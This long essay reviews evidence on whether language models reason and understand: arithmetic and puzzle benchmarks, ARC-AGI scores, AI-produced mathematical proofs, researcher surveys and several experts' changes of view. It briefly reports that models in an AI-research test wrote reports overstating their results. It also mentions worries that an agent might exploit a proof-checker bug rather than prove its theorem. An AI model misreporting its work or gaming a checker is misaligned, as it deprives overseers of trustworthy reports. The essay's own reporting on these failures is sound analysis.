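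In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, thinks the outlook for full explanations is much better than this suggests. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an older image-recognition network. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He says that most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights are now understandable too, which would make substitutes such as transcoders unnecessary. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers would still have to find out how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

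## Reasoning tests, from school arithmetic to open mathematical problems

Tracing a circuit can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but the claim that models cannot reason about new problems is about what they can do in general. Researchers have tested this claim by giving models problems they hoped were new, starting with altered school exercises. By late 2026 the problems included one that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

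### School arithmetic with an irrelevant remark

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations. Because the problems are on the web, models may have been trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore turned 100 of them into templates with changeable names and numbers, much as other researchers had posed familiar sums in base nine. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models.

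Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, which suggests that some originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o, however, scored almost the same on the old and new problems.

The researchers also made problems harder by adding conditions. In one example, a phone call lasts 60 minutes:

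| Price of the call | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| $0.60 a minute, then $0.50 after 10 minutes | $31 |
| The same, then $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 |
| The same, with 25% off any bill above $10 | $18 |

Accuracy fell with each added condition, and it fell faster as the conditions piled up.

The best-known result came from adding irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly small. The small kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and a version of Llama 3 both subtracted the five and answered 185. Across a set of such problems, scores dropped by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, did significantly worse than it had without the added remarks.

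Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". Nearly every number in a school exercise has a use, so a model that has learned to use them all will subtract the small kiwis, even though their size is irrelevant. The researchers also put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without irrelevant remarks, but this helped only some of the models. A pupil might also assume that every number has a use, but would probably not make this mistake after reading eight correct solutions.

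Another part of Mirzadeh and colleagues' case is weaker. They divided the new problems into 50 sets of 100 and took the differences between a model's scores on these sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart for one small Google model and about 15 for a Microsoft model. But chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model gets each problem right with a probability of 80%, its scores have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. A pupil who understands the mathematics but makes careless mistakes in about one problem in five, at random, would show the same variation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues would not expect from such a pupil.

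These models are now more than two years old. Later results in mathematics make it very unlikely that the best current models solve school problems by repeating memorised solutions, though an irrelevant remark might still occasionally mislead them.

### Puzzles that grow until the models fail

Reasoning models were supposed to fix such weaknesses. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested several of them on four puzzles whose difficulty depends on a number N. Four of its six authors had also worked on GSM-Symbolic.

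| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one free space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Row N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for N = 3 |
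| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into given stacks, moving only the top ones | Depends on the stacks |

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. On puzzles beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored close to zero. Just below that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

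Two further findings looked bad for the models. When the researchers put a correct procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, often after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They concluded that reasoning models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

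### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most discussed reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared the same month and credits a language model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. It points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but the experiment included such cases and counted them as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised the inclusion of these cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, but they note that the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle.

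Lawsen also objected that long solutions would not fit into the models' output. With 13 disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues now leave out everything above 12 disks. But most models collapsed before nine disks, when the list of moves needed only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen admits this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Some outputs did include a statement that the list would be cut short. But stopping early cannot be the whole explanation, because with eight disks the models typically made a wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves.

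A constant rate of small errors does not explain the collapse on larger puzzles. A model that makes each move correctly with probability *p* completes *T* moves with probability *pᵀ*. If it solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time, *p* is about 0.998, and it should solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but did far worse than 66% with eight, so each move became less reliable as the puzzle grew.

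Lawsen got the most striking result by asking for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves. Several models nearly always wrote a correct program, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that standard programs for these puzzles probably exist in the training data, and compare a model that uses software to a student who wants a computer to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. Their point about training data is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a common programming exercise. But their own test with this puzzle also relies on a known method. Writing out hundreds of moves by a known rule tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure accurately more than whether it can solve a new problem.

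River Crossing with three pairs is the best evidence in the study because it is short, solvable and less familiar. A careful person could solve it with pencil and paper, but reasoning models in early 2025 were unreliable at it. This does not show that their reasoning was an illusion, since the written steps made them more accurate on puzzles of medium difficulty.

### Tests designed to be new

In 2019 the engineer François Chollet introduced a test called ARC, now ARC-AGI-1, to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rule might be to mirror a shape or to fill every closed outline with red. People can usually see the rule quickly, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Because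 every puzzle has its own rule, sceptics took low scores as evidence that language models had only the skills they had practised and could not acquire new ones.

The low scores lasted about five years. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems stayed below 20% until 2024, when a competition with a $600,000 prize attracted more than 1,430 teams. The best entry reached 55.5% with limited computing power. Chollet changed his view of the newest models around then. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. In May of that year, Chollet and colleagues reported in the paper *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%.

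ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small game-like worlds without instructions, so the player must find out what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Human testers could solve every world, while the best models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test.

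| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Best models: under 1% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% (November 2026) |

The November figures come from the ARC Prize organisers, whom the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, higher than Astra.

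The gap between 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one shows how much the surrounding software matters. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, while the adapted one shows what Astra can do with suitable support. Even the lower score is far above the one that counted as evidence of inability eight months earlier.

The test's designers raise a more serious objection in *ARC-AGI-3*, warning that systems can overfit even a carefully built collection of fixed puzzles because developers increasingly train on material aimed at it. Some of the 95.8% may therefore come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Such practice does not give the model the rule of a puzzle it has never seen, but it makes the result weaker evidence about other kinds of tasks.

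### From small improvements to famous conjectures

Whenever a test has a known answer, that answer may have been in the model's training data. Using open mathematical problems largely removes this doubt, because nobody has published their answers.

In 2025 AI systems made modest progress on such problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, beat the best known result on 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36. The improvements were small, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, thought an expert could have found any one of them in a few months (Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)). In early 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, still asked the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward each.

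As late as August, AI's greatest successes were answers to some of the hundreds of questions left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had become the first AI to solve a Millennium problem, by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down.

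On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, summarise what was in them:

- The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems.
- By its own count, it fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.
- 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.
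- 78 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement.
- OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October and repaired 14 others.

OpenAI said a single AI agent had produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. She thought the paper was horribly written and needed an AI model's help to read it. At its core she found "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the constructions that experts had been using.

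djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the overall change by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen within six months. This is more than between 1992 and 2025 combined, when the record for one year was four. The same analysis found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Mentions are a rough measure of importance, but a difference this large does not depend on the exact ranking.

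### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function. For a complex number *s* whose real part is greater than 1, the function is an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other values of *s*, where it is sometimes zero. The hypothesis states that every zero other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of 1/2.

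The zeros control how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from the usual estimate. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly √x. For *x* = 10²⁴, these limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹², so the second is a billion times smaller.

In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but Anthropic reported that it had raised the proven share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

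He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. This is probably more than people had ever written in that language, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
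2. The code compiles without errors, and dozens of people had confirmed this.
3. Two independent tools found that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Two of these checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he built one of them because people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a checker instead of proving its theorem. He has not seen an agent do this unless somebody told it to.

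Nobody has written a version of the proof that people can follow, which makes it hard for mathematicians to learn from it. Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). This also counts against the strong reader claim, since no reader has made sense of the proof.

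The model's share of the credit is less clear. Alpöge says that he guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). The October papers are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, while the Riemann hypothesis proof is better evidence of how hard a problem a model can help solve.

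### Why retrieval cannot explain a new proof

A model can retrieve a solution only from a source that contains it. For an obscure problem, that source may be a paper that everyone overlooked. Unpublished work could also be a source if a model somehow had access to it. Before OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, rumours circulated among mathematicians about the origins of the proof, and the company denied all the allegations (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). But it is hard to believe that someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis and passed up the fame and the million-dollar prize, leaving the proof where only a language model would find it.

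A sceptic can still argue that the model retrieved the individual steps and merely combined them. Much of the October work did use known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He nevertheless called the solutions "deeply creative", and noted that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

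The number of possible combinations counts against this view. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, nearly all of which would fail to prove the result. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If one attempt takes 20,000 tokens, even 20 million tokens allow only 1,000 attempts. The model must therefore have been extremely good at choosing steps that would work, which requires more than knowing each step from a textbook.

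Some of the choices also differed from what people had tried. One problem asked whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof does not use such a definition.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to achieve a "novel" goal, and they stress novelty to exclude memorised solutions. A valid proof of an open conjecture meets this definition because it uses logical steps to reach a goal that nobody had reached before. So by the critics' own definition, at least some language models can reason, and the general claim that language models cannot reason is false.

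### Search, checking and training

A sceptic can still object that the successes were selected from many attempts. Full solutions to 63% of 372 problems come to about 234, or 6% of the 4,000 that OpenAI tried, which is far from reliable. But mathematicians had not solved these problems, and we would not call a person who solved 6% of them a poor reasoner. The failures do mean that nobody can predict which problem a model will solve, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to depend on it.

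Automatic checking can also make a system look more dependable than the model inside it. If a model's proofs are right only 1% of the time, 500 independent attempts will contain at least one correct proof with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A checker can find that proof and discard the rest. Without the checker, a user would mostly get wrong proofs. This helps explain how the same kind of model can prove a theorem and then make a silly mistake in conversation. But the model must still produce a correct proof in a feasible number of attempts, because the checker can only reject bad ones.

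The sceptics' best remaining argument is about training. Where a program can mark the answers, as in mathematics and coding, developers can give a model enormous amounts of practice. Success in these areas may be weak evidence of how well a model handles problems that no program can mark. If so, the sceptics' claim that models do not reason would survive, but only for questions where a right answer is hard to define.

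### Research without an answer key

The evidence on such questions is thinner and less favorable to the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems that would be as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better, but even they did not fully solve the task.

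Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original researchers rejected both results.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. The contrast with the October proofs fits that description. In mathematics, a model can follow a strange idea for hours because a checker will eventually establish whether it worked. A researcher looking for a better training method has to judge which experiments are worth running, when a disappointing result means the idea is wrong, and whether an improvement is large enough to matter. Models that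 exaggerate their findings are bad at that last judgment.

Still, one training method and two research questions are a small sample, and judging open-ended work involves opinion. Epoch AI's blind test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rather than the unreleased model that wrote the October proofs, so some of the gap may be a difference between models. Testing the same model on both proofs and open-ended research would show how much.

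## Who changed their minds, and what moved them

In mid-2022, half a year before ChatGPT, researchers in language technology were almost evenly split over whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In a survey from the winter of 2024–25, researchers answered a related but different question. The rest of the evidence about who changed their minds comes from individuals, few of whom have publicly explained why.

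### An even split in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Its lead author, Julian Michael, also wrote the sequel to the octopus story. Respondents said whether they agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". They also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

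Of the respondents, 51% agreed with the statement, and their average guess was that 49% would. So researchers were divided and knew that they were. The statement is about what some model could do, so a person could agree with it and still think GPT-3 understood nothing. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the word as they thought the field should. Many complained about this, but no more than 5% rejected the question as badly posed.

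Of the 480 people who completed the survey, Michael and colleagues analysed the 327 who had recently published at least twice at the field's main conferences. That is about 5% of everyone who met this condition. The groups differed widely:

| Group | Agreed that a text-only model could understand |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 51% |
| Men | 58% |
| Women | 37% |
| People in the United States | 61% |
| People in Europe | 31% |

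Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association. If 61% of the Americans and 51% of all respondents agreed, then about 37% of the others did. Weighting the two groups by membership puts overall agreement at 0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37, or about 45%. Membership is only a rough guide to who publishes, but the even split probably resulted partly from who answered.

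Agreement rose to 67% when the statement covered models that learn from images and other data as well as text. The restriction to text, which Bender and Koller's argument depends on, therefore changed the answer of about one respondent in six. A third still rejected the claim for models with richer data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language, so most respondents would not have accepted a high score on such a test as proof of understanding.

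### A different question two years later

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from fields including language technology, machine learning and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents chose, from a list of possible criteria for intelligence, the ones they thought current systems such as ChatGPT lack. Only 36% chose "language understanding". Højer and colleagues see this as a change from the even split of 2022.

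That conclusion is doubtful, because leaving a box empty is not the same as saying that a system has the ability. The list also included embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment, and 47% left that box empty although ChatGPT has no body. If only 53% of the people who thought understanding was missing ticked its box, the same share as ticked embodiment, then the 36% who ticked it would represent about 68% who thought it was missing. That estimate is probably too high, since some people may have skipped embodiment because they considered it irrelevant to intelligence, but the 36% is still weak evidence of how many thought understanding was missing.

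The comparison also uses the wrong question from 2022. ChatGPT accepted images by late 2024, so the statement about models with richer data is a closer match. In 2022, 33% disagreed with that statement, close to the 36% in the later survey. Opinion may have shifted a lot between the two surveys, or not at all.

The respondents of 2024–25 were much less willing to apply other words to these systems. Only 29% agreed that current systems are intelligent, and 59% said that they lack reasoning. When respondents chose which of several entities they considered intelligent, chatbots based on language models ranked between ants and amoebas. Students were the most likely to call current systems intelligent, at about 56%, compared with 48% of postdoctoral researchers and 23% of senior researchers. The respondents gave these answers nearly two years before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, so the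 59% is a poor guide to what the same people would say about reasoning today.

Neither survey followed the same people over time, so neither can show that anyone changed their mind. The age gap, for instance, could mean that newcomers are more open to the idea while older respondents' views haven't changed.

### Five people with a record

For some participants, it is possible to compare what they said at different times:

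| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Google Translate lacks understanding (2018); GPT-3 is "clueless" (2022) | The words that chatbots produce have some meaning, so some thinking lies behind them (2023) | Chess and Go programs, better translation, answers to hard questions, poetry |
| Andrew Ng, machine-learning researcher | Avoided the question, by his own account | Language models understand the world to some extent (2023) | Othello-GPT, and models that follow instructions across languages |
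| Salvaggio, writer on AI | Extended the parrot metaphor to AI agents | Gave up the metaphor for agents, but still denies that the systems think (2026) | None about the models; his audiences stopped listening |
| Sébastien Bubeck, OpenAI | GPT-4 shows "sparks" of general intelligence (2023) | Language models are part parrot, part spark, and the balance is shifting (2025) | Progress from school mathematics to problems no person can solve alone |
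| Emily Bender, linguist | Language models cannot learn meaning from form (2020) | The same (2026) | Their training on form alone; no theory that would support claims of reasoning |

Hofstadter is the only one of the five who publicly reversed a negative judgement about what such systems do.

### Hofstadter's reversal

Hofstadter is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a prize-winning 1979 book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. In January 2018 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about the shallowness of Google Translate. Its subtitle, reproduced in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate*, called the program "a long way from real understanding". In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *The Crucial Quality Missing From Google’s Translator*, he complained that people had always tried to make machine translation work without asking what meaning is.

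Hofstadter was still a sceptic in June 2022. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in *The Economist*, he called the achievements of neural networks astonishing but denied that the networks were conscious, and concluded that GPT-3 was clueless. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed this, arguing that GPT-3 could answer "I don't know" but needed an explicit instruction in the prompt to do so.

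A year later, Hofstadter described the collapse of his beliefs in a podcast interview, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter* (2023). He said that people who consider the output of systems like ChatGPT inherently meaningless hold a "misleading and misled opinion".

His reason goes back to a program he wrote in the mid-1960s, which built sentences by choosing random paths through a grammar and filling in random words. Some of the sentences sounded fairly meaningful. He asked himself what his own sentences had that these lacked, and decided that only his words tracked things in the world. On this view, symbols have meaning when they correspond to real things consistently over a long time. In 2023 he thought that chatbots' words did this to a great extent, so he felt obliged to grant them meaning. He argued that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking brings some degree of consciousness.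 He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knows how far down it current systems are.

Only the first step of that argument bears on the meaning claim, and it is by far the strongest. The later steps need more support. Othello-GPT's activations track the board very well, but few people would say it is even slightly conscious.

Hofstadter kept his old standard for meaning but changed his opinion about which machines meet it. He had never ruled out, in principle, that machines could match people, but he had expected it to take hundreds of years. A series of results changed that forecast, beginning with the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and continuing through Go and translation to fluent answers and poetry. He named no experiment on the internal workings of a language model, although such experiments test something close to his standard.

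He said he would not have expected deep thinking to come from networks whose signals travel in only one direction. That description somewhat understates what the systems do, because the network runs again after each new token, so the whole process contains a loop.

Hofstadter remains critical of chatbots. In the interview he mocked a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails at *n* = 1. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems without experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities. His criticism is consistent with his new view, since a sentence has to mean something before it can be false. He mostly expressed dread to Kim, because he expected such systems to surpass people within years.

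### The reader of an experiment

Andrew Ng is the only person in the table who named a laboratory result. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, a newsletter letter from August 2023, he wrote that he had avoided asking whether AI systems understand anything, because no accepted scientific test can tell real understanding from the appearance of it. He still thought there was no such test and that the question was therefore one for philosophy, but he now felt comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent. He called Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration" that they build world models.

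Ng had "little doubt" that the Othello result carries over to models trained on ordinary text. In 2023 this was a large extrapolation, because ordinary text describes the world far less completely than a list of moves describes an Othello game. Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku has supported his view in small areas such as the geography of Texas.

Ng's other example has held up better. A model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages, which Ng thought was hard to explain without some understanding. Haiku's use of the same features in several languages is now direct evidence of concepts that are not tied to any one language.

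Ng also reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, agreed with him in conversation that language models understand the world. This exchange only establishes Hinton's position in 2023, although some accounts of the dispute list him among the converts. In Kim's interview, Hofstadter recalled Hinton saying that part of him regretted his life's work. That was a change of heart about the technology's consequences, not about whether models understand.

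Second-hand descriptions can even make it seem that someone changed their mind when they did not. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (who is not the Margaret Mitchell of the parrots paper) co-wrote *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023), a survey of the arguments on both sides. Højer and colleagues cite it among works that point to surface patterns as evidence against understanding. Gupta and Pruthi cite a 2025 text of hers among works that connect world models with humanlike understanding. These citations do not show that she switched sides. A survey of a debate does not commit its writers to either side, and a person can think that world models matter for understanding while doubting that language models have good ones.

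### Giving up a metaphor

In a viral 2026 post, Salvaggio wrote that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame", which looks like a concession from the sceptics' side. He had previously called agents, systems in which several copies of a model direct one another, "stochastic flocks".

He explained on Cybernetic Forests that many people stop listening when they hear the phrase, which he noticed while defending it to a room of agent designers in San Francisco. Margaret Mitchell's article on why AI is not a stochastic parrot also made him wonder whether "flocks" was the right extension of the metaphor. After some friction with Bender, he doubted that he was the right person to defend her work in his own words.

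None of these reasons is evidence about what a model can do, and Salvaggio did not offer them as evidence. He changed how he communicates, but he still writes that he knows language models "are not thinking machines", so it would be wrong to count him as a convert.

He also argues that the main criticisms still apply as the models improve, because serious critics never relied on the technology being useless. It can still be unclear who is accountable for code that works, and a useful system can still waste resources. He is right about such criticisms, but his argument does not extend to the parrots paper's claims about what a model lacks, and later evidence has weakened some of them.

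### Why Bender has not moved

Bender has often restated her position. In an encyclopaedia article finished in January 2026, she suggests that people who test models for reasoning are reading it into a series of likely next words. She writes that claims about models' abilities remain unsupported unless someone has a theory of how the system as built produces right answers more often than chance.

That demand is reasonable, and researchers have begun to meet it for some tasks. The account of how Haiku adds two numbers is a small theory of this kind. Nobody has such a theory for a long mathematical proof, but a proof's validity does not depend on how a tester interprets it, so the lack of a theory is a weaker objection there.

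Bender published the article in June 2026, months before the wave of mathematical results. It therefore cannot show how she would respond to them.

### The debate at the museum

Bender and Bubeck met on stage at the Computer History Museum in California on 25 March 2025. Eliza Strickland, an editor at *IEEE Spectrum*, asked them whether language models understand or just mimic their training data.

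Bender argued that understanding involves the speaker and the situation as well as the words, while training gives a model only the words. She said a chatbot makes sense to us because we are the ones making sense of it. She called the claim that language models understand extraordinary, and said that it would need extraordinary evidence and that the data for checking it must not be hidden. If researchers can't see the training data, their tests may measure only how closely the system models that data.

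Bubeck described rapid progress on benchmarks but denied that they show understanding. He thought people can judge understanding only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it can go. Understanding is "in the eye of the beholder", he said. He also suggested a different question, which is whether the chatbot has helped *you* to understand more.

Bender and Bubeck agreed on more than the billing suggested. Bender said that any benchmark is a small selection from a much larger world, and Bubeck partly agreed. Both thought it unwise to talk about chatbots as if they were people. Both also disliked the term "AI", though for opposite reasons. Bubeck found it misleading because he thought language models were intelligent in a different way from humans, while Bender preferred "automation".

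Events of the following year challenged an argument from each side. Bubeck said that language models might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but that people would not accept them until humans fully understood them. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can follow. Bender's point about hidden data is a good objection to most tests, since leaked answers can inflate a score, but a much weaker one for open mathematical problems.

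The Computer History Museum reported no audience vote, so there is no record of whether the debate changed anyone's mind. In their closing statements, the speakers turned partly from whether the models understand to whether people should use them. Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts, where she considers it worse than nothing. Bubeck advised people to try the tools and judge their value for themselves.

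### A comment in Nature and a reply

On 2 February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that some AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Eight days later, Bender responded to one of their arguments in her lecture on dehumanisation.

Bender traced that argument to a December 2021 blog post by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. He objected to "modality chauvinism", the assumption that a mind needs particular senses, and drew on the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Daniel Kish, who is blind. If people can develop concepts without sight or hearing, the argument goes, no single sense is required, and a language model's lack of senses does not rule out understanding. Under the heading "Still finding this argument in 2026", Bender pointed to the comment by Chen and colleagues.

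She objects mainly on moral grounds. She says that nobody can show that language models have inner lives, relationships and full personhood, and that the comparison therefore likens blind and deafblind people to something "patently not human", specifically because of their disability.

The comparison can offend, and it also proves less than its users need. Keller could touch, smell and taste, and she learned words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand. Her life shows that a person can understand language without sight or hearing, but not that text alone is enough. Still, Bender's objection does not refute the narrower point that no particular sense is necessary for having concepts, which people can make without likening anyone to a machine. The objection also does not address the comment's main conclusion. Answering that would require an argument about what the systems can do, which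 Bender is unlikely to offer on those terms because she regards intelligence as an ill-defined concept with roots in race science.

### What seems to move people

Seeing what the systems can do appears to have moved people more than papers did. Hofstadter and Bubeck both cited the systems' performance. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, also revised his view around the time of OpenAI's o3. Only Ng cited an experiment on a network's internal activity, and he had previously withheld judgement rather than denying that models understand.

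However, people may not have changed their minds for the reasons they give. Ng read about Othello-GPT around the time ChatGPT became a worldwide sensation, so we cannot tell from his letter whether the experiment alone would have persuaded him. A model's performance can also move opinion in either direction. GPT-3's answers led Hofstadter to call it clueless in 2022, and its successors' answers changed his mind within about a year.

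Bender's argument explains why she has not changed her mind. She holds that a system cannot learn meaning from form, for reasons unrelated to its performance, so better performance gives her no reason to reconsider. Her position is consistent, at least for systems trained only on form, but today's chatbots are trained on more than form.

People with a theory of meaning can still change their minds, as Hofstadter did with one that was decades old. He could do so because his theory named something he could see happen, which was words continuing to match the world. Bubeck's position is about as hard to disprove as Bender's, because if understanding depends on who is judging, no failure of a chatbot can show that he is wrong.

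### Why public statements mislead

Five people are too few to establish any of this, and they are not a random sample. Famous sceptics who change their minds make news, while people who read the same evidence and keep their views usually don't write about it.

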